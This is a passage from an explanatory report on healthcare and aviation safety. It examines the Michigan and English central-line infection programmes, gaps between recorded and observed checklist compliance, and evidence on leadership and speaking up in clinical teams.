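6. The programme had what the authors call "hard edges". If a unit failed to send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive and could ask the unit to leave. They also invited nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse did, but some said that threatening to call had worked.

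This account is plausible, but nobody had done fieldwork while Keystone was running. Dixon-Woods and colleagues relied on the original plan, the leaders' experience and general social science, and they describe the mechanisms as "well-informed hypotheses" that they did not test. Every unit received the whole package, so there is no way to tell whether the workshops mattered more than the chlorhexidine, or whether the T-shirts mattered at all. The researchers also set out to explain the average result, not why some units did better than others.

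Such an explanation is still useful to anyone who wants to copy the programme, because it suggests what to reproduce besides the checklist and what to examine if the copy fails. The 2011 paper also advised future programmes to check first that the problem was not already under control. That advice fits what happened in England very well, but it may not have been a pure prediction, because Dixon-Woods was also involved in studying the English programme.

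### Matching Michigan

Matching Michigan ran from April 2009 to March 2011 under the National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, and included nearly all of England's intensive care units. The first group of adult units started at a mean of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. By the end, the rate across all the groups was 1.48, a fall of 60%. A simple before-and-after comparison, like the one in Michigan, would have made this look like a clear success.

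The English units joined the programme in four successive groups, like the surgical specialties in the Norwegian trial, except that the order in England was not random. Each new group started with roughly the infection rate that the previous group had reached after its training, so units were already improving before they joined. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace.

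The staggered start was an imperfect test because units in the later groups could hear about the programme and start improving before their turn. If they did, the programme caused some of the apparent background trend. The infection figures were also imperfect. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a more recent account of national surveillance, notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported these infections.

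The English result also raises doubts about the size of Michigan's success, because central-line infections had been falling since about 1990. Pronovost and colleagues argued that rates outside Michigan did not fall by nearly as much during their study, but they collected no data from non-participating units. Keystone probably worked, given the later randomised trial, but some of the 66% drop in infections may have been part of the longer decline.

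### Inside the English units

To find out why Matching Michigan had added so little, Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part. They observed staff for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 of them. In one participating unit, staff said the programme had transformed their care. In five, they said it had strengthened work already under way, and in the other 11 they gave it little or no credit for what they did.

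These groups reflect how much credit staff gave the programme, not how well they looked after central lines. Some of the 11 units followed the recommended practices closely but credited earlier efforts for them, so it would be wrong to conclude that 11 of the 17 units had poor care or a poor culture.

Matching Michigan copied most of Keystone's components but little of the community around them. Each group of units had two training events, lasting a day at most, and the first dealt only with collecting data. Few people attended the later online sessions, and staff from different units did not meet again. Most staff had little contact with anyone who worked differently, so they assumed their own practice was normal.

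The parts of the programme meant to change culture fared worst. Only three of the 17 units handed out the safety survey, and 11 struggled to involve an executive. One unit's safety team met only by email. Eight units understood that staff should use the checklist while inserting a line, but only two consistently did so.

*The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* (Abimbola, Patel and colleagues, 2019) treats the English research as a prospective use of the Michigan theory. As a test of that theory, the research gave a mixed result. The six mechanisms were largely missing and the programme added little, as the theory would predict. But infections fell by 60% anyway, so hospitals don't need those mechanisms to reach a low infection rate, and may need them only to improve faster than they otherwise would.

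### Distrust of a government programme

By 2009, English hospitals had faced years of government pressure to reduce infections. From 2001 they had to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. Inspectors gained new powers in 2006, and by 2009 some hospitals' income depended partly on showing compliance. Many staff found these measures harsh, and some saw Matching Michigan as another of them. One consultant (a senior doctor) complained that "it was dumped on top of us from above".

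The organisers promised to use the infection data only for learning, but some staff suspected that the government would use it to judge or shame them. Having respected clinicians in charge did not fully overcome this suspicion. The clinical lead, Julian Bion, was a former president of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, and is also an author of the ethnography, which is critical of the programme. Other staff were insulted by the suggestion that they needed to catch up, and in one unit somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

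Pressure from managers could make things worse. A senior nurse said that after hospital executives emailed the unit to ask why it had not submitted its data, staff went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how they inserted lines. Critics of Ontario's surgical checklist mandate suspected that something similar had happened there.

But compulsion also helped some units. In the five that used the programme to strengthen existing work, local leaders cited it when they asked for resources, and told reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. Keystone also used threats, but staff may have accepted them because hospitals had joined voluntarily and the threats came from intensive care clinicians they respected. Aveling, Martin and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* that peer pressure and direction from above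 work best together.

Their other example suggests that professional ownership isn't enough either. In a British project to improve lung cancer care, a chest physician led the work, the Royal College of Physicians backed it, and 30 hospital teams visited one another and chose their own improvements. Teams randomly assigned to a control group improved by similar amounts on every measure except the share of patients receiving active cancer treatment, which rose by 5.2% in the project and 1.2% in the control group. So a programme that clinicians trusted also added little to the existing trend, although its aims were much more varied than preventing one kind of infection.

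A Canadian children's hospital had some success with more central control. *Implementation of a central-line bundle* (Goldman, Rotteau and colleagues, 2021) describes how the hospital first left training and audits to individual units, then brought in a central audit team and standard training. Infections fell by 30%, even though some intensive care staff thought the hospital's rules were less strict than their own and nursing leaders complained of too many targets. The hospital also introduced disinfecting caps for the lines during this period, and there was no control group, so central control may not have caused the fall, but strong local ownership was not essential to it.

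### Leaders, and numbers that staff believed

The English unit that staff described as transformed had tried to reduce infections before, with little success. When it began collecting data for Matching Michigan, it found that its infection rate was much higher than anyone had realised. Infections fell to zero after a young consultant built a team of doctors and nurses, followed the new rules himself and insisted that everyone else did too. Nurses observed senior doctors as well as juniors.

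In other units, a single enthusiast was not enough. One nurse described a consultant who loved the programme and six others who refused to use it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that agreement among senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how a unit responded. Successful leaders believed in the programme, had their colleagues' respect, and listened to objections but knew when to insist.

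Leaders also needed data that their colleagues trusted. In the transformed unit and the five that built on earlier work, staff generally accepted the infection data and acted when the rate was high. Some of the other units dismissed a high rate as bad data and changed nothing. Others took a low rate as proof that they had no problem, though their records were sometimes too poor to support that.

Even accurate records can mislead a single unit, because the numbers are so small. Suppose a unit has 150 catheter-days a month, which was fairly typical in Michigan, and a true rate of 3.7 infections per 1,000. It should expect 0.555 infections a month. If infections occur independently, the chance of a month with none is:

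e^(−0.555) ≈ 0.57

A unit with the average infection rate at the start of Matching Michigan would report no infections in more than half of all months. In any given month of the programme, almost two-thirds of units reported none, so many of their staff could easily have concluded that their unit had no problem to solve.

### Had England already made the change?

The simpler explanation is that English units had little left to improve when Matching Michigan began. The government had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, and one consultant said the only real difference was "wearing a hat". England's starting infection rate was already less than half of Michigan's. Bion told Infection Control Today that the units were "already performing well at the beginning". The ethnographers saw staff routinely using chlorhexidine and washing their hands, including in the two units outside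 the programme. When Michigan's programme began, fewer than a fifth of its hospitals included chlorhexidine in their line kits.

This accounts for the average result better than leadership does, because even an excellent leader cannot reduce infections much in a unit that already has almost none. It also explains why units improved before joining, which leadership within the programme cannot explain by itself.

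Early adoption does not explain everything, though, because units can have a policy without following it. *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, a study of 250 hospitals, found lower infection rates only in units that had a written policy, monitored it and reported at least 95% compliance. In England, a junior doctor described inserting lines wearing only gloves for protection, because one consultant did it that way and would not allow anything else. The transformed unit had been subject to the same national policies as other units, but its infection rate stayed high until new leaders took up the problem.

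The evidence that leadership made the difference is still thin. Only one unit changed dramatically, and it started with a high infection rate, so it had more room to improve than most. An unusually high rate in a small unit also tends to fall by chance. The ethnographers could not verify the infection rates that units gave them, and a leader will look more impressive when their unit has just reached zero infections.

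The units whose senior staff dismissed data showing high rates are more informative, because early adoption cannot explain why they failed to improve. They had the same tools and national programme as the other units. Dixon-Woods and colleagues do not say how many such units there were. Unless they were common, better leadership would have helped some English patients without changing the national figures much.

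## How often is a check recorded but not done?

In one Copenhagen operating room, nurses recorded 89% of the surgical checklist as done, but video of the same operations showed staff completing 47% of it. Most hospitals know how staff use their checklists only from records like these, and Ontario relied on them too when its hospitals reported near-perfect use. Such records measure reported compliance, the share of checks marked as done. Measuring fidelity, which is how closely people carried out a check as intended, requires an observer or an instrument that registers what they did.

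### Forty-five operations on video

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied 45 gynaecological operations from 2021 using video and sound recordings from the operating room. The hospital's version of the WHO checklist had 28 items and appeared only on a computer screen. The circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and keeps records during surgery, ticked off about 25 items per operation, but the recordings showed that staff had done about 13.

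The researchers gave each operation three scores. "Compliance" meant that the team held each of the three pauses at the right time. Every team held the first two, but only 36 of the 45 held the last one. Nurses recorded the last pause in 42 operations, so at least six of the recorded pauses were skipped or held at the wrong time. "Quality" was the share of items that someone said aloud at the right time (the 47% figure). "Engagement" was the share of people in the room who stopped other tasks and paid attention. It fell from 86% at the first pause to 66% at the last.

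These teams covered fewer than half of the items in the first two pauses, but a hospital that checked only whether those pauses took place would have given the teams a perfect score.

### What a tick was worth

Matching totals can hide a poor record. Someone mentioned the risk of aspiration (stomach contents entering the lungs) in 30 operations, and nurses ticked that item in 31. But the video and the record disagreed in 19 operations. Let F be the number of operations in which the nurse ticked the item though nobody said it, and M the number in which somebody said it but the nurse left it blank. Then:

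F + M = 19 and F − M = 31 − 30 = 1, so F = 10 and M = 9

Nurses therefore ticked the item in 21 of the 30 operations where someone mentioned the risk (70%), and in 10 of the 15 where nobody did (67%). Anyone reading the record could learn almost nothing from the tick. The same calculation gives these results for other items:

| Item | Said aloud | Ticked | Ticked but not said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the first cut | 45 | 45 | 0 |
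| Patient's consent | 32 | 42 | 11 |
| Risk of aspiration | 30 | 31 | 10 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 | 31 | 29 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 | 40 |

Nurses also seem to have ticked items in blocks. In 31 operations they ticked all seven items in one group from the first pause, including blood loss, antibiotics and the anaesthetic machine. In the other 14 they ticked almost none. That pattern would be unlikely if they had been listening for each answer.

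The 47% figure understates what staff did, because the researchers treated silent checks as not done. Staff checked the anaesthetic machine and the pulse oximeter, but announced each of these checks in only one operation. They counted sponges and instruments aloud every time, but often too early to qualify as part of the last pause. They also sometimes confirmed the patient's position earlier than the list required.

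A more generous score would give full credit for these four items in every operation. Counting all items equally, the video showed 541 of a possible 1,260 completed, or 43%. (The published 47% appears to give the three pauses equal weight.) The extra credit raises the total to 704, or 56%, while nurses ticked 1,086, or 86%. The scoring of those four items therefore explains less than a third of the gap. Staff may have done other items silently, but not the introductions, which have to be spoken.

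The recordings came from one operating room, and nearly all the operations were planned. The cameras had been there for almost a year, so staff had probably grown used to them. If the cameras still affected anyone, they probably made people more careful.

### British hospitals after the mandate

British hospitals also had to use the checklist, and almost all reported that they did. But Gawande wrote that observers saw staff follow "critical elements" in only 9% of cases. His figure probably comes from *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013). Researchers watched 294 operations in five hospitals, and teams attempted the final pause in 26 of them (8.8%).

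If that is the source, Gawande's wording makes British practice sound worse than it was. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of operations. They shared all the required information in 55% of those pauses, which is 48% of all operations. That is far above 9%, though still far below what the hospitals' own audits suggested.

Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 42% of operations at one hospital and 100% at another, while the type of surgery made no clear difference. The researchers took this as a sign of problems with organisational culture, but staffing and training also vary between hospitals, so culture may not be the whole explanation.

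A surgical team can complete the form and read the checklist aloud while some members pay little attention. In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, British staff completed the paperwork for every operation the researchers watched, and staff said that internal audits showed the checklist was used in over 90% of procedures. But some people were distracted, dismissive or absent during the checks. At a hospital in a low-income country, the researchers watched a nurse fill in the form during surgery, speak only to one junior surgeon, and put the form on top of a cupboard.

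### Fuller forms in Split

Hospital leaders can get staff to fill in more of the surgical safety checklist. At the University Hospital of Split in Croatia, the director sent an official letter in April 2024 stressing that the checklist was mandatory. Managers then met each department head and head nurse, and later reviewed the forms with department heads during an annual audit. Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025) examined 1,437 paper forms and found that average completeness rose from 78.3% to 94.7% (*Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*).

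Nobody observed the operations, so the rise may have come from staff doing more checks, recording more of the checks they already did, or ticking more checks they had not done. In Copenhagen, nurses could have raised their recorded score from 89% to 100% without anyone in the room saying more of the checks aloud. The Croatian study also had no comparison group and did not measure what happened to patients.

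Completion of the section listing the surgical team rose from 71% to 100% straight after the director's letter, the largest improvement of any section. Krstulović and colleagues point out that the person running the checklist, usually the circulating nurse, can fill in this section without help. The section for the final pause, which needs several busy people at once, reached only 88%. Leaders clearly changed how staff handled the form. They may also have improved the checks, but the forms alone are not enough to establish that.

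### Locked controls at Bedford

Aircraft recorders can show whether pilots performed a check even if nobody was watching. On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its gust lock on. The lock holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The jet ran off the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. Investigators had found the same kind of fault, a locked elevator, after the 1935 Model 299 crash, and by 2014 checklists to catch it had existed for decades.

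The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) lists a missed flight-control check among the causes of a fatal accident. The check requires a pilot to move each control as far as it will go in both directions, which would have revealed at once that the controls were locked. The aircraft's data showed that the same two pilots had not completed the check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) counted two complete and 16 partial checks in the last 176 takeoffs, including the fatal one, which leaves 158 takeoffs with no check.

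A pilot who had flown with one of the two men several years earlier remembered him doing a full control check before every flight. By 2014 the two flew only with each other, and the NTSB thought they had probably come to accept skipping the check gradually.

The company had passed two safety audits. The second, in 2012, certified that it had an effective safety management system, but the auditor watched no flights because none were scheduled. The auditor confirmed that the company had suitable checklists and that its pilots' use of them was tested each year in a simulator. Nobody had recorded a skipped check as done, but the audit would have been as misleading as a false record to anyone who relied on it.

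The aircraft's design also contributed to the accident. A mechanism should have kept the pilots from advancing the throttles far with the lock on, but it let the throttles move three to four times as far as intended. If it had worked, it would most likely have prevented the accident even though the pilots missed the check.

The NTSB asked the business aviation industry to find out how common such omissions were. The National Business Aviation Association's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.6% of flights and no valid check before 2.0%. A check could count as partial if the pilot left just one control surface short of its full travel, so not all of these flights were as dangerous as the one at Bedford. But only about 1% of business operators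 had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those that did were probably more careful than average.

The crash had little lasting effect on other pilots. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.8% before the crash to 1.5% after it, but had risen to 2.0% by the end of 2015. The overall share with a missing or incomplete check hardly changed.

### When people say the right words

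The Copenhagen researchers missed checks that staff did silently. Listening to a checklist can also lead researchers to count checks that weren't done, because people can give the right answer without looking. In *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener describe the crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, whose crew took off from Dallas–Fort Worth without extending the flaps. The cockpit recorder captured the correct responses to the checklist, but the reply about the flaps came less than a second after the question, which left little time to look at the lever or the dials.

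Degani and Wiener observed 72 flights and saw how a check could be recorded but not done. Pilots often answered as soon as they heard an item, especially when busy, and in some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up to verify the answer. Some pilots called out several items together and got several answers back. At night, some crews took out the card but did not turn on a light to read it. The study wasn't designed to estimate how common these habits were.

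Observers can also change the behaviour they are trying to measure, so Degani and Wiener did not tell crews exactly what they were studying and took no notes during flights. The NTSB warned that even an auditor who had flown with the Bedford crew might not have seen how often they skipped checks.

The best way to measure a check depends on what it involves. Flight data can show that a pilot moved the rudder fully. Video with sound can show whether a surgeon explained the risky part of an operation, although someone has to decide in advance whether a silent check counts. An organisation that can't watch every job could watch a random sample and compare it with the records for those jobs, to learn how far it can trust the rest.

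### Why people skip checks or tick them anyway

None of these studies removed one cause at a time to see whether fidelity improved, so the evidence about causes is mostly indirect. If nearly every team skips an item, the list is probably badly designed, but if some teams do it reliably and others don't, the problem is more likely to be how each organisation works, including its culture. By that test, the final pause in British hospitals looks like a problem with the list, since teams rarely attempted it and it fitted poorly with how they finished an operation. The pause before the first cut looks more like a problem of culture or management.

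Time pressure can come from a checklist's timing or from the organisation's culture. In *Surgical checklists*, O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013) surveyed 107 operating-room staff at an Irish hospital, and surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses commonly agreed that lack of time was a barrier. Yet in Copenhagen the pause before the first cut typically took only about 42 seconds. Getting everyone free at the same moment is probably harder than finding the time. Some Irish anaesthetists complained that the checklist came when they were busy with the patient's airway, and a hospital could fix that by moving the checklist to a different point in the operation. But in a report that Degani and Wiener quote, an airline captain began the takeoff while the flight engineer was still behind with his duties, although waiting would have taken only 30 seconds. That was a failure of culture, because the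 captain put speed ahead of the check and no one made him wait.

Some items seem pointless because they don't apply to the work being done. Staff in Split had earlier told researchers that parts of the list did not apply to every kind of surgery, and a hospital should remove or adapt such items. Useful items can also seem pointless if they rarely find anything. The NTSB suggests that pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a fault may come to see it as less important. The Bedford crew's control check was quick and could prevent a disaster, so the problem was the crew's habits and the lack of supervision. Staff who believe in a checklist may still not follow it properly. Most of the Irish staff strongly agreed that it improved safety, but the most common response to the statement that everyone stops and listens was "strongly disagree".

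Duplicated checks are mainly a design problem. In Copenhagen, the checklist asked teams to confirm the operation twice, and they did so in 60% of cases at the first pause and in every case just before the incision. People may skip a check more readily when they know another is coming. But the patient was awake only for the first check, so teams that skipped it gave the patient no chance to correct a mistake. Degani and Wiener advise repeating only a few critical items, especially those that may change, such as the flap setting after a runway switch.

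A record is also less reliable when the person making it is not doing the work. In Copenhagen, only the circulating nurse could tick the boxes, but some items were the responsibility of the anaesthetist or surgeon. A nurse who did not hear an answer had to interrupt, leave a blank or guess. This is a fault in the recording system, which the hospital could change so that whoever does each check also confirms it. Culture makes the problem worse if it leaves the nurse afraid to interrupt. The Irish staff commonly named lack of assertiveness as a barrier, and one comment mentioned "intimidation by senior staff".

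Penalising staff for blank boxes is mostly a management failing, and so a cultural one. In Split, the written procedure makes the person running the checklist personally accountable for a complete and accurate form. Staff can answer "no" or "not applicable", so a form can be both complete and honest. But a nurse who circles "no" may have to explain it to a surgeon, and an auditor who looks only for blanks won't question a "yes". Under the Bedford company's manual, pilots could be dismissed for wilfully ignoring procedures, but nobody monitored their flights, and the chief pilot responsible for enforcing the rules was one of the two men skipping the check.

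The form can add to the pressure. The Irish hospital required signatures from the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the circulating nurse, which nurses saw as a particular obstacle. O'Connor and colleagues suggested testing whether compliance improved without all three signatures. That test would be useful if someone also watched the operations, because a shorter form is easier to complete whether or not anyone does the checks.

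## What makes people speak up, and how much depends on their leader?

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated operation in which a surgeon gave medical students a wrong instruction. Most students challenged him if he had earlier said their opinion was important, but most did not if he had told them to save their questions. The way a leader treats juniors can therefore affect whether they object minutes later. The evidence that leaders change how real teams talk over months, or that this protects patients, is much weaker, because most of it comes from surveys that measure leaders, teams and results at about the same time.

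### From a doubt to a change of plan

A nurse in an English intensive care unit doubted that a patient needed a central line, because the patient was receiving so little of the drug it was meant to deliver. The nurse told the registrar, a doctor in specialist training, before the procedure began. The registrar ignored the comment, then struggled and failed to insert the line. Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues (2017) report this case in *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, which draws on the same fieldwork as the study of Matching Michigan.

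The nurse spoke up in time, but it made no difference. Speaking up prevents harm only if somebody notices a problem, judges that it matters, expects to be heard, describes it clearly and gets a response. A checklist can help at each step, but it helps least with getting a response.

A checklist helps most with noticing problems. It tells people what to look at, and it makes the surgeon describe the plan so that others can see when the operation departs from it. But the list covers only a few moments, and staff who don't know what the surgeon is doing the rest of the time can hardly object to it. Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, surveyed staff after operations in three Swiss hospitals, all of which used the WHO checklist before the first cut. Staff rated how well informed they had felt about what the surgeons were doing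 and planning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trainee doctors averaged 6.3, while anaesthesia staff, who cannot easily see the wound, averaged 4.8.

People who notice something odd may still decide that it is fine. In *Facing hierarchy*, a study of trainees in a simulated obstetric case, the supervising doctor, played by a more senior trainee whom the participant knew, endorsed a wrong decision. One trainee who went along with it explained that senior doctors have clinical experience behind their decisions. Such deference need not involve fear, and it is often reasonable, since the senior person usually does know more. A checklist avoids the problem when it sets the standard in advance. A nurse needs no clinical judgement to see that the patient has not had antibiotics in the last hour, but can't use the list to judge whether a surgeon is cutting in the wrong place.

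Whether people expect to be heard depends largely on what happened the last time they spoke up. According to a senior nurse, consultants at one English hospital shouted at nurses and did not listen to them, so nurses would find it very hard to challenge a consultant. A checklist gives those nurses a turn to speak without giving them a reason to believe it will help.

Speaking up clearly is difficult because it can seem impolite. Tarrant and colleagues watched a nurse hold out a sterile gown to a consultant and ask whether he wanted to put it on. He said no, and the nurse left it on the edge of the trolley in case he changed his mind. A gentle question lets a senior colleague treat a lapse as an oversight, but it is easy to refuse. A checklist can supply direct wording that nobody has to take personally, but only for the problems it includes.

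A checklist cannot make people respond well when a colleague speaks up. A hospital can add a rule that lets a nurse stop the procedure, as Michigan's programme did, but the rule works only if managers support the nurse who uses it.

### How intensive care staff correct one another

Official guidance on raising concerns often focuses on whistleblowing and formal reports. Tarrant and colleagues found that staff in the 19 units they visited dealt with many problems in a few seconds of ordinary conversation. When a registrar was about to inject a drug into a central line without cleaning the port, a nurse said, "I'll get you a wipe for that." When a registrar went wrong with a needle and pierced an artery, a consultant who saw it going wrong said only "Stop".

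Staff also used jokes, public embarrassment and quiet words in private. If these failed, they could go to someone more senior. One senior nurse told the medical director about a doctor who would not wash his hands despite reminders. The nurse said that the next day the doctor "virtually stripped off and showered".

These methods usually kept practice safe, but they depended on people's relationships. An infection-control nurse saw doctors wearing watches against the rules and said nothing, because she needed their cooperation with her other work. Some doctors said they were also wary of correcting nurses, who ranked below them, in case it looked like bullying.

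Informal correction can also enforce the wrong rule. When a registrar followed good practice by asking for a surgical cap before inserting a line, two consultants mocked him, and one told the other to send him for his "lucky hat". Everyone in that exchange spoke freely, but the senior doctors had the wrong idea of what was normal.

Tarrant and colleagues conclude that it is "simplistic" to attribute silence to a lack of communication skills or formal reporting. Their observations support this, since several of the nurses who failed to change a doctor's mind had spoken politely and at the right time. The study is less useful for estimating how often people stay silent, because the observers had no clinical training and spent only a few days in each setting. They could easily have missed hazards that nobody mentioned.

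### Edmondson's furniture makers and heart surgeons

Much of the research on psychological safety starts from Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), which studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. People often describe it as a hospital study, perhaps because they confuse it with her 1996 research on drug errors, in which nurses on one ward found it natural to report a mistake, while nurses on another felt they were on trial.

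The company made office furniture, and 427 team members completed the survey. Edmondson also asked two or three managers outside each team to rate how well the team learned, and visited some of the teams that learned best and worst. In one successful team, which stained furniture, members thanked colleagues who pointed out drips on a finished part. They used to look for a fault to hold against the other person.

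Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much teams said they learned through habits such as asking for help and discussing mistakes. When the outside managers rated the teams' learning, the figure was 35%. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because a team in a good mood may rate itself highly on everything, which makes the two measures rise together even if neither affects the other.

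Edmondson's study gives only modest support to the idea that leaders create psychological safety. Coaching by the leader was a marginal predictor of it, and she measured coaching with three questions about whether the leader was available, not what the leader did. She called her findings on the causes of psychological safety tentative.

Leaders are much more prominent in *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (Edmondson, 2003), which covers 16 heart surgery teams learning a less invasive way to operate. The new method changed everyone's role, so the surgeon depended more on what other people said. From 165 interviews, Edmondson found that teams whose members spoke up easily tended to adopt the method more successfully. These teams also tended to have leaders who explained why the change was worth the trouble and played down their own status.

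Staff at one hospital kept retelling a story about a nurse who dropped a freshly removed vein graft on the floor during an operation. The surgeon said nothing and went to take another. The team learned more from his reaction about the consequences of admitting a mistake than they could have from a policy. The retelling also suggests why trust can be hard to rebuild, since a story about a surgeon who shouted would presumably spread just as widely.

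Ease of speaking up correlated with successful adoption at 0.55 on one measure and 0.47 on another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 16 teams, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value from just above zero to about 0.8. Edmondson treated the results as a test of whether the idea was plausible. Good communication with wards and departments outside the operating room predicted success more strongly than speaking up within it, and support from senior hospital managers showed no relationship to success. Heart surgery departments are unusually independent, so the last result may not apply elsewhere.

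### When leaders ask for other people's views

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) looked more closely at status in *Making it safe*, surveying 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists, who manage babies' breathing support. In some units the professions felt similarly safe, while in others doctors felt far more comfortable than everyone else.

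The gap was smaller where the doctors in charge were "inclusive", meaning they invited other people's contributions and showed that they valued them. Nembhard and Edmondson argue that leaders need to do both. Staff who have long gone unasked tend to stay quiet without an explicit invitation, and a leader who asks but then dismisses the answer soon loses the benefit of asking.

They used only the ratings of nurses and therapists to measure inclusiveness, because doctors may think they are inclusive when nobody else does. In a later talk, Edmondson (2013) said they had thrown out the leaders' own ratings, since leaders "always rate themselves well no matter what". A hospital that asks its surgeons whether junior staff can challenge them will probably learn little about whether those staff actually can.

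Leaders' inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the differences between units in psychological safety. But the people who rated the leaders also gave more than nine-tenths of the answers about psychological safety, in the same survey. A unit with enough staff and few recent disasters might score well on both measures, whatever its leaders did. Only 58% of the invited units took part, and 46% of the staff contacted replied. All the units had joined a programme to improve care, so they were probably more open to change than most.

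### Two experiments with opposite results

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only the leader's behaviour. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues trained 55 medical students on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The researchers randomly assigned 28 students to a surgeon who followed an encouraging script, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time."

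The surgeon later told every student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted a student as speaking up only if the student questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). The difference of 52 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval 30 to 75) is very unlikely to be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or level of training.

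Barzallo Salazar and colleagues conclude that a discouraging environment makes trainees speak up less. But no group worked with a surgeon who was neither encouraging nor rude, so the study cannot show whether discouragement made students speak up less or encouragement made them speak up more. If, say, 80% of students would have challenged a neutral surgeon, the main task is to stop surgeons silencing people. Ordinary politeness is not enough if only 30% would have, and surgeons then need to ask for objections.

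Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, tested the other remedy, training the people who ought to object. Their experiment was also randomised and used a simulation. Anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on speaking up did not speak up more than those who had not.

The federal agency AHRQ took this to mean that changing safety culture requires more intensive programmes. But the workshop may also have trained the wrong people. If anaesthetists stay quiet because they expect the surgeon to ignore or humiliate them, teaching them better phrasing won't get them to speak up. This explanation fits what Tarrant and colleagues saw in intensive care, and it is a good reason to work on leaders first.

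The two experiments don't fairly compare training leaders with training subordinates, however. The students encountered the surgeon's script during the operation itself, while any benefit of a workshop has to last until people need it. Practising anaesthetists also have many more fixed habits than students do. The students had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, so they could easily notice the mistake. In a real operation, the leader's manner would matter less if nobody had spotted the problem.

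The surgeon in the student experiment followed a script, so the result doesn't show whether a hospital can get its own surgeons to behave that way. Real authority is also hard to act. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, actors playing doctors came across as dismissive when they were supposed to be authoritative, and staff running the sessions wondered whether this had made the doctors easier to challenge. Real senior doctors may write a trainee's reference, so they could silence more people than actors do.

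Team training has given mixed results outside simulations too. *Interventions to facilitate interprofessional collaboration in the operating theatre*, a review, describes two studies that combined it with briefings. Communication improved for surgeons and anaesthetists but not for nurses in one study, and teamwork improved only for nurses in the other. Training might well help only people whose leader is prepared to listen. A more informative trial would test this by giving some teams training for junior staff, some a leader who asks for objections, some both and some neither.

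### Can an organisation change how its leaders behave?

Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran a randomised trial with managers in a global healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and varied what the meetings were about. The encouragement came by email, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*. They asked one group of managers to invite employees to say what was important to them and where they needed support. These meetings, which focused on employees' needs, raised psychological safety.

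This is stronger evidence than the hospital surveys because the researchers randomly assigned managers to receive different emails. It suggests that an organisation can change a leader's behaviour cheaply, at least in an office. But people who report feeling safer in a survey would not necessarily tell a surgeon to stop.

The Swiss study by Tschan and colleagues came closer to that situation. The researchers asked surgeons to pause once during each operation, at a moment they chose, and gather the whole team for 30 to 90 seconds. The surgeon explained the state of the operation, the next steps and any problems that might arise, then asked for questions and concerns. The researchers compared 165 operations before the change with 206 after it, using questionnaires that nearly everyone completed in or near the operating room.

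Each person answered, on a seven-point scale, whether they could have raised an issue at any time. The average rose by 0.37 for the staff who hand over instruments, 0.34 for anaesthesia staff and 0.28 for circulating nurses and technicians. These are small gains from scores that were already close to 6. The trainee doctors' average stayed at about 6.1, which means either that they already felt free to speak or that they were reluctant to admit otherwise on a form.

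Anaesthesia and circulating staff found it harder to speak during difficult operations, and the briefing did not help them more in those operations than in easier ones. That is a serious limitation, since an unspoken doubt is likely to do the most harm in a difficult operation. The study also had no control group, everyone knew about the new routine, and nobody counted actual objections. Surgeons held the briefing in 96% of operations, but a researcher was in the room each time. Experience with checklists elsewhere suggests that the figure would fall once the researchers left.

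### Who should lead the surgical pause?

For *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist*, Elam, Louis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 51 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and administrators in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. In all five countries, interviewees reported that staff resisted the checks more when nurses led them. A Canadian nurse said that colleagues did not pay attention to someone who was "just the nurse".

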